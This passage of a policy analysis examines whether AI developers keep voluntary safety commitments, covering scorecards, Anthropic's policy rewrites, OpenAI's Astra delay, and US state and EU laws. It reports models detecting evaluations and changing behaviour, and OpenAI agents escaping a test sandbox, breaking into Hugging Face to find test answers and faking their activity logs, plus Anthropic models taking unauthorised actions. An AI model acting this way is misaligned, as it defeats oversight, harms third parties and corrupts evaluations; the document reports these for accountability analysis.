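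Small changes in these scores mean little. The institute added two indicators in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. The experts choose their own weights within each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. A few indicators also measure something other than safety. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a political call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. xAI, which had answered before, did not return the survey in 2026. This may have contributed to its fall from D to F, but the reviewers also found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

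Stanford's index measures openness more generally, including what data a company used to build a model and what effects the model has had. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers, who averaged 40 out of 100. Stanford Report's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) described this as a marked fall from 58 the year before. Part of the fall is probably due to a change in which companies were scored. Midjourney and xAI got 14 each, among the lowest scores in the index's history, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

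For the 2024 edition, the Stanford team asked developers to submit reports, and on average they disclosed information on about 17 indicators that they had never made public. In 2025 only seven of the 13 companies submitted reports, and the team compiled the other six itself, including those for Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). Some of the openness of 2024 therefore came from a direct request. The FTC's repeated undercover tests probably improved shops' behaviour in a similar way, but the FTC did not need the shops' cooperation to get a result.

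### Silence and good drafting

Haninger and Thompson could compare the label on a game's box with the game itself, but the people who score AI companies usually have only what the companies disclose. A company therefore fails on a practice it follows but doesn't mention, as Anthropic did on access to its weights, and can pass on one it describes well but doesn't follow.

The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well for setting a threshold, even one too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an outside audit, even if it then hires an auditor who knows little about the subject. They also note that xAI committed to publishing test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report.

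Companies can also meet the literal words of a vague promise while leaving serious gaps, and scorers who go by those words have to pass them. A year after the first White House signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, on their programmes for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. He argued that Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's programmes technically met the commitment but left out important problems, such as users getting around a model's safeguards with prompts.

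The 2026 grades allow a rough comparison between what companies documented and how their models performed. Of the institute's six areas, only current harms draws on outside researchers' tests of released models, and it also covers privacy, incidents and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had documented almost no testing, each got an F for assessing risks but a C- for current harms. Meta got a D+ for assessing risks but a D- for current harms. This comparison is inconclusive because current harms covers so much else, and everyday safety tests are little evidence of whether a model could help build a weapon. Still, it is a reason not to assume that companies with better documentation have safer models.

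Full and honest disclosure might not be enough either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of the largest developers. Publication solves the problem when the obstacle is a trade secret. But recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so a company could accurately publish a misleading result. Rost's ratings are one analyst's judgment of six cases, and he offers the pattern as a hypothesis. Label audits don't have an equivalent problem, because products such as refrigerators don't detect tests and change how they perform.

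An outside auditor, of the kind six companies promised in September 2026, could settle many of the simpler doubts. It could confirm, without publishing the details, that a company restricts access to its weights, which would meet the companies' objection about secrecy.

### Promises that pay to publish

The White House signatories seem to have kept the promises that help them sell their products. All 16 described what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, and 15 listed uses they considered inappropriate, which helps a company blame customers who ignore the warning. Only five published tests for severe risks, and five published the results of attempts to make their models misbehave. All four indicators belong to the same commitment on public reports. Some signatories, such as Adobe, had little reason to test whether an image generator could help someone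 make biological weapons, but that cannot explain such a large difference.

Commercial interest alone doesn't predict the scores, however. Protecting model weights fits a developer's interests at least as well as any other promise, since a thief who copied them would have the product, yet that promise scored lowest. The scores seem to depend on whether a company gains by publishing, and a developer has almost no reason to describe how it guards its weights. The ranking in the table is therefore a poor guide to which promises companies kept, and probably least reliable for security.

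This differs from the pattern in the label audits, where labels were least accurate when accuracy would have cost the producer money. A researcher could catch a missing loot box label by playing the game. But a scorecard gives an AI company the same zero for not disclosing a test whether the company ran it and disliked the result, ran it and saw no reason to mention it, or never ran it.

Business customers may be able to get developers to disclose more. In the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four developers that sell only to other businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on disclosing what went into building their models. A business can ask for these details before it signs a contract, an opportunity that users of a free chatbot don't have. With only four such companies, other differences between them and the consumer firms could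 explain the gap, but it is much larger than any that the White House or Seoul commitments produced.

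## What AI developers did when a commitment became costly

The most useful evidence on whether firms keep promises only when doing so is easy comes from cases where keeping one meant delaying a model or spending heavily. The scorecards cannot be used to test this prediction. Most of the known cases involve Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Anthropic's Level 3 safeguards

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, with higher levels for more capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required Level 3 for any model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If tests could not rule that out, Anthropic promised to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. It expected the security part of Level 3 to take up roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

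Anthropic kept this promise. In May 2025 it could not rule out the ability in its new model, Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with Level 3 safeguards, including software that screens questions and answers for weapons content. Anthropic (2026) described the burden on its operations as reasonable.

The same month, Anthropic made its Level 3 security standard easier to meet. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that security had to stop. The new version excluded all insiders working for a state, and any employee who had, or could request, standing access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level did not warrant protection against either group. It published the change with the altered wording marked, and outsiders could test the screening by asking the model for forbidden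 help. But they could not tell whether Anthropic would have met the earlier security standard in time, or whether it met the new one.

The public learned of smaller lapses only because the company reported them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal and extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one led to rushed work.

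### Late and missing reports in 2025

The companies that signed the White House commitments had promised a public report on each significant new model. Writing a report is inexpensive, but waiting for it can delay a release by weeks while rivals launch their own models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its report about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI also released Grok 4 without the usual report.

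Anyone could see, without a leak or company statement, that these reports were missing, but that did not get them published on time. The commitments contained no penalty, and their ambiguous scope let Google and OpenAI argue that they had not broken them.

### Anthropic's pause clause

Anthropic's best-known promise was to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, describes the first version as a commitment to pause, though the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, was that the system "implicitly" required a pause. Anthropic has since changed the clause several times.

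| Version | When Anthropic would stop | What could release it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | It would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up | Nothing specific in the clause |
| May 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | If a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own |
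| February 2026 | It would delay a highly capable model if no competitor was close, or if all close competitors had strong safeguards and its own were weaker | In the first case, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| July 2026 | The same two cases; otherwise it "would strongly consider pausing" | The same |

"Highly capable" in the last two rows roughly means a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. For a model with about that ability, the 2025 policy required security strong enough to keep a foreign government from stealing the weights. To illustrate the difficulty, Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strictest standard of weight security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Keeping the promise could therefore have meant stopping for a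 long time while competitors continued.

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, before any model had forced it to decide whether to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe, though it accepts that this situation had not yet arisen. It adds that Anthropic's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic was blunter in a statement to Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

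Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. Crossing that threshold would not have required security against governments, so the timing does not show that a pause was imminent. Outsiders could compare the old and new texts but had no way to know how close Anthropic's unreleased models were to the higher threshold.

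The new policy also added duties. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead, and must get an outside review if the report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments, and has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months early. The system was meant to match everything that outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme had found, and Anthropic itself judges whether it succeeded.

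### OpenAI and Astra

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has also allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI has said that it would announce any such adjustment. The clause on rivals in Anthropic's 2025 policy is similar.

In August 2026, following the framework became expensive for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had tested an upcoming model, Astra, and told a reporter it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities. A model at that level could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's rules for this level cover development inside the company as well as release, so it had to secure its training before it could continue.

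A delay could have weakened OpenAI's position against Anthropic. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Anthropic had said days earlier that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (OpenAI). It held back some larger runs longer and restarted its biggest on 28 August under new security requirements. It also began monitoring everything the model did and required a model to pass an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use it (OpenAI).

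OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. It was the first model OpenAI had rated critical for cyber risk. Paying customers were to get it within days, though OpenAI restricted its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI seems to have kept its promise at some cost, which is better evidence than a published framework. But OpenAI itself ran the tests, wrote the new requirements and decided it had met them. A company might notice if someone else's model broke into its systems, but nobody outside OpenAI could have seen a training run stop. The public knew about the pause because OpenAI announced it.

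In September the press reported that OpenAI had also shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests. Shelving a model is a bigger sacrifice than delaying it by a few weeks, so this is probably the strongest sign that OpenAI's internal standards can stop a release. Again, outsiders could not have discovered the problem themselves, because they never had the model.

### Anthropic after the rewrite

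Anthropic has had only a narrow written duty to pause since February 2026, but it has held back work three times since then.

Anthropic first paused some of its work after incidents, disclosed in July, in which its models took unauthorised actions during testing. It stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It revealed this on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The pause may already have been in force in mid-August, when Anthropic was saying that it did not need to slow down. Fortune's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) counted Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security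 efforts* describes the fixes, which include software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test and alerts a person. In October the company went further and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

The third case appeared to be the most expensive. On 30 November, the month its shares began trading, Anthropic said that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the company, which will judge its own progress, might extend the delay in January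 if that progress was unsatisfactory.

Anthropic's chief executive said that the company's delay in training its latest AI model was voluntary and that no incident had forced it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a general halt, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, but he wants the industry to slow down. Reports such as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) rely on his announcement. Without it, outsiders would have had no earlier date to compare with the new one, because Anthropic had not said when the training would start.

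Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. If investors thought the delay was harmless, the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when restraint seriously harmed the company. Investors may also have been reacting to rumours, which Anthropic has not confirmed, that it had found a way to use AI against encryption, and one morning's trading isn't enough to tell why the shares rose.

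The waiting period that Amodei wants before a company uses a much stronger model to build the next one is a better guide to what a company gives up by showing restraint. He proposes that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. A company that accepts a longer wait if its competitors must wait too is behaving as the eight-firm example predicts.

### Learning or retreat

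Anthropic's rewrite of its policy can be read as learning from experience. A policy written in 2023 for chatbots was bound to fit badly once models could use computers and write software for hours. The company found that its biology tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but could not show that it was dangerous either. Older schemes also changed their criteria. After *San Andreas*, the ESRB began requiring publishers to submit hidden content. The film board gradually allowed more violence in PG-13 films without announcing a change of standard. Anthropic was more open than the film board, since it published each version and explained the changes. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

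The other reading is that a promise does not bind a company that can rewrite it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now dismiss all such promises from AI developers.

The reasons for a change help to distinguish learning from retreat. A company that learns a test measures the wrong thing has a good reason to change it, whatever its rivals do. The ambiguous thresholds are a reason of this kind. Competition is not, because Anthropic expected it. The 2025 policy already covered the case of a rival with weaker safeguards, and a promise to pause matters mainly when competitors are unlikely to do the same. If a lone pause would make the world less safe in 2026, it would probably have done so in 2023 as well. That is a reason never to have made the promise, and it gives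 little support to the idea that Anthropic learned something new. The retreat reading is therefore stronger for the pause clause, while the learning reading fits several of the smaller changes.

Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults about the policy, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. But the February policy had promised to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, while the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promises them to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited copy to the others. That version was still current on 2 December (Anthropic), so the delay announced two days earlier had not led to any new written duty.

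The delays after February weaken the case that Anthropic retreated, but they don't refute it. They suggest that its leaders are willing to hold back a model when they think it wise, but the old clause was meant for cases when they would rather release it.

### Who has to agree to a change

Under the older schemes with strong enforcement, a company could not change the rules that applied to it. A studio that lost its argument with Breen's office had to cut the scene or release the film without a certificate, and every theatre owner would know. Marvel had to break the comics code in public before the association changed its rule on drugs. An appliance maker cannot raise Energy Star's limit on a refrigerator's electricity use.

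These schemes still changed their rules, often in the industry's favour, as when the studios' association loosened the film code. A separate body therefore doesn't guarantee high standards, but a company that wants a rule changed must persuade that body or break the rule publicly. Anthropic could avoid both in February because it changed its policy before any model had reached the point where the old rule would have constrained the company.

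Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust can object to a change, but the policy gives it no veto. It does have a veto when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because rivals' models are already as risky, since both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is a real check, though both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

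Rost, following the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, lists three conditions for accountability: outsiders can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Anthropic partly meets the first condition by publishing versions of its policy. In February it explained itself to the public rather than to a competent body, and no outside body could reject the explanation or penalise the company under the policy.

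*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a joint standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. Testing alone would not stop companies from rewriting their commitments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that companies must also be obliged to fix what the testers find, with clear responsibility for doing so. The body would also have to control its own rules. If its members could vote to relax a threshold as soon as it became expensive to meet, the body might be as lenient as the jury of film producers was before 1934.

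### Promises that leave no trace

Case reports cannot show how often developers keep a promise when doing so becomes difficult. Suppose keeping a promise became difficult for a developer ten times, and it quietly kept the promise eight times, quietly broke it once and publicly rewrote it once. The public record would contain only the rewrite. It would be the same if the developer had quietly broken the promise nine times and publicly rewritten it once.

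The gaps probably don't cancel out. A company gains admiration, and perhaps a higher share price, by announcing a pause, so it is more likely to report keeping a costly commitment than breaking one. But a routine decision to keep a model in testing for another week isn't news, and critics write much more about broken promises than kept ones. These biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger. We also can't infer much about the conduct of Google, Meta and xAI from the scarcity of cases, because they may have kept their promises, broken them, or never faced a costly test.

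Anthropic has also weakened its rules on reporting breaches. In its 2025 policy, the company promised to periodically publish information about internal reports of possible non-compliance. Since February 2026, it has promised to inform its board when it confirms a breach involving a material safety risk, but has said only that it "may provide public notice".

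## The threat of law behind AI commitments

In February 2026 Anthropic gave the lack of effective regulation as one of its reasons for dropping its promise to pause. In the economic models, companies make such promises largely to prevent a law, so the promises should strengthen or weaken with the likelihood of one. That likelihood has risen and fallen several times in the United States since 2023, which allows a rough test of the prediction.

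### Threats and promises since 2023

Regulation looked likely in 2023. OpenAI itself was calling for governments to license the most powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. When the first seven companies signed the voluntary commitments at the White House that July, the European Union was negotiating binding rules, as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time. In October, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

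The next serious threat of law came from California, where the legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI's leaders opposed it and that eight of the state's members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

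When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he repealed Biden's executive order on AI. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court, so the federal government was now working against state regulators.

Anthropic's Mythos model briefly made binding rules seem more likely. The company restricted the model's release in April 2026 because Mythos could find thousands of software flaws without human help, and the White House drafted an order that would have made developers submit their strongest models for review 90 days before release. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May. The version he signed on 2 June asks companies to submit models 30 days before release, and they can decline without penalty. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes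 Silicon Valley's objections as decisive. The companies had argued that compulsory review would slow them down while Chinese rivals faced nothing similar.

Ten days later, the government used another power, export controls, to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not US citizens (CSIS). A developer could therefore suddenly lose part of its market without any new statute, though this power was not tied to the developer's safety promises.

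| Period | Threat of law | What developers did | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2023 | High: US order in preparation, EU rules under negotiation | 15 companies made the White House commitments | Yes |
| May 2024 | High: SB 1047 before California's legislature | 16 companies promised in Seoul to hold back models whose risks they could not control | Yes |
| Early 2025 | Falling: Biden's order repealed | Nine more companies published frameworks; OpenAI and Anthropic loosened some rules | Unclear |
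| September 2025–January 2026 | California's threat became law | Publishing a framework became compulsory there | Not a test |
| February 2026 | Low: White House challenging state laws | Anthropic dropped its pause clause | Yes |
| April–June 2026 | Rose, then fell | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to government tests before release | Yes |
| September 2026 | Low in Congress, higher in the states | Six companies signed the Joint Commitment | Unclear |
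| November 2026 | President opposed regulation; California sued OpenAI | Anthropic delayed training its next model | Unclear |

Four of the seven usable rows fit, and the other three are unclear. If the unclear rows count as failures, the result is no better than chance, since seven coin tosses give at least four heads half the time. If they count as successes, the probability of getting all seven by chance is 1 in 128. The conclusion depends almost entirely on how someone scores those three rows, and reasonable people would score them differently.

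The early 2025 row is hard to score because the companies published those frameworks to meet a deadline they had accepted in Seoul, when regulation seemed more likely. In September 2026 the president still opposed federal legislation, and Duball described Congress as deadlocked. But state officials were investigating OpenAI, and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) noted growing calls for tighter guardrails. In November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Anthropic announced its delay eleven days later, so the threat of federal law is unlikely to explain it.

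Other events also affected what the rows record. Mythos alarmed officials and gave developers their own reasons to be careful, as did the attack on Hugging Face that summer. So promises and threats could rise together even if neither caused the other.

Anthropic's explanation of its February decision also suggests a motive other than the one in the models, where a company makes promises to avoid a law. Anthropic argued that a lone pause would only let less careful rivals set the pace. A company that believes this would make weaker promises when a law is unlikely, as the models predict, but it would welcome a law that also bound its rivals. The timeline is consistent with both motives, but what companies have asked legislators for gives some indication of which one applies.

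### California makes frameworks binding

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, is the milder bill that Newsom signed a year after his veto. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The Act applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

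- publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of release, including summaries of its tests for catastrophic risks;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
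- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks or about whether it is following its framework.

Smaller frontier developers have some of these duties. The Act also protects employees who report dangers or violations to the state.

The Act's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The smallest companies that the Act covers in full have revenue of about $500 million a year, or $1.4 million a day, so one violation would cost them less than a day's sales. The Act does not specify whether a release that breaks a framework is one violation or many. For a company deciding whether to hold back a valuable model, the publicity of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine.

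Some of the earlier lapses would have violated SB 53. Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would be a violation today if the model was over the computing threshold. Google called the release experimental, but the Act covers any release to outsiders for their own use. The Act penalises a company for breaking a promise, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from abandoning its pause clause, because a company can withdraw a promise if it publishes the new text and its reasons.

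The threat of law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. In February 2026 the Midas Project made the first public allegation of a breach, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to prevent them from deceiving their developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, even though it was a high-risk model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the model's safety report. The allegation does not seem to have led to a penalty. OpenAI would have found it harder to defend itself if the framework had described the safeguards precisely.

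### The incident that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the test's only link to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

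At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. The fourth occurs when a model, outside a test designed to elicit deception, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

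That last definition might have applied because investigators found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. The agents had also attacked another company. But the Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the state could reasonably conclude that the risk was not catastrophic.

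The public learned the details because OpenAI disclosed them and let in outside investigators on its own terms. The investigators' review covered 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded (Mission Local). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, and the first annual summary, which will omit company names, is due by 1 January 2027.

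A group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, issued a subpoena around the start of October and sued on 16 November. He accused OpenAI of making AI agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users, according to Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the suit blames the missing safeguards for the attack. OpenAI also faces a class action under California's computer fraud law (Duball).

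### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, and their laws differ from it mainly in deadlines, penalties and auditing, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
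| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Before Illinois, New York and California both considered requiring outside evaluators and dropped the idea. The proposal met fierce opposition in New York, and California's legislators added it in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote (CSIS). Illinois kept the requirement, and the governor signed the bill despite strong opposition from the Trump administration (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

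The Illinois law answers some of the questions about auditors that the Joint Commitment left open. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, payment cannot depend on the result, and the auditor must see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor's main task is to judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following a framework the developer wrote. Certification of Responsible Care members had a similar weakness and no measurable effect on emissions.

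These laws probably affect AI development outside the three states. Lawmakers estimate that the three make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, since building a separate model for a single state such as Illinois would be impractical.

### Europe's code of practice

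The European Union passed a law first, then published a voluntary code that signatories can use to show they comply with it. The AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Code of Practice, published a month earlier, sets out how to meet those duties in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that don't sign the Code have to show compliance in some other way.

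Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. In 2026 Meta did sign the Joint Commitment, which has no penalty and no regulator. One company's choices are weak evidence, but they fit the prediction that companies sign promises more readily when the promises demand less of them. Meta must still comply with the Act, but without the convenient route that the Code offers.

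The European rules cover more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights (CSIS). Under the safety chapter, signatories agree to bring in outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions. They must also give the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and any updates. A company can still revise its framework, but the office will see the new version and can object that it no longer satisfies the Act. California's attorney general has no comparable power over a framework that a company has properly published.

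Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of $10 billion is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use these powers. Its incentive to act against American companies depends partly on trade relations with Washington.

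### False promises and consumer law

A promise outside these laws can still create liability if it misleads customers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, as it did in the *San Andreas* and TRUSTe cases.

If a bank chose a model because the developer advertised constant monitoring of its agents but did none, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case. A promise to stop training a dangerous model is harder to bring under consumer law, because few customers choose a chatbot on that basis. A company that made the promise sincerely and later withdrew it in public has also not obviously deceived anyone. SB 53 is broader here, because its ban on false statements applies even if no customer relied on them, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in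 good faith.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is not a finding that a company lied, but it could produce internal records, which the scorecards lack, to compare with public statements.

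The timing of the investigation complicates the claim that the federal threat was weak. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the investigation began in the summer, before the Joint Commitment, and reports that it would likely escalate appeared around 30 September, the day after the signing. Trump praised the companies for policing themselves while his government was investigating them. He did not include the FTC when he listed the agencies that would catch misuse of AI (Duball).

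### Delaying a law or preparing one

Supporters of voluntary schemes argue that they let an industry and its regulators find out what works before anyone writes it into law. The findings in SB 53 support this. The legislature described published safety frameworks as a best practice the major developers had already established, and cited inconsistent reporting as the reason to make them compulsory. The duties that recur across American and European rules are to write a framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them (CSIS), and all four resemble what the companies had promised in Seoul.

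*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, makes a similar case, arguing that disclosure produces the evidence for later laws. It also calls for stronger assessment and fuller incident reporting. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, by contrast sees a path towards self-regulation and calls the 2026 commitment "in many ways a positive step".

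Critics reply that voluntary commitments give politicians a reason to do nothing. Duball describes the Joint Commitment as a stopgap for federal legislation, and the June order replaced a compulsory review with a voluntary one. Malhotra's experiments make it plausible that modest programmes reduce demand for legislation. But Congress might have failed to act anyway. House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed its inaction on an "elusive" consensus and the pace of the technology, which had made an earlier set of proposals obsolete.

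The defeat of SB 1047, which critics sometimes cite as evidence, concerns lobbying rather than voluntary commitments. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years. If so, lobbying caused the delay, and a company can lobby against a bill whether or not it has made voluntary commitments. Newsom's stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public false confidence (KQED).

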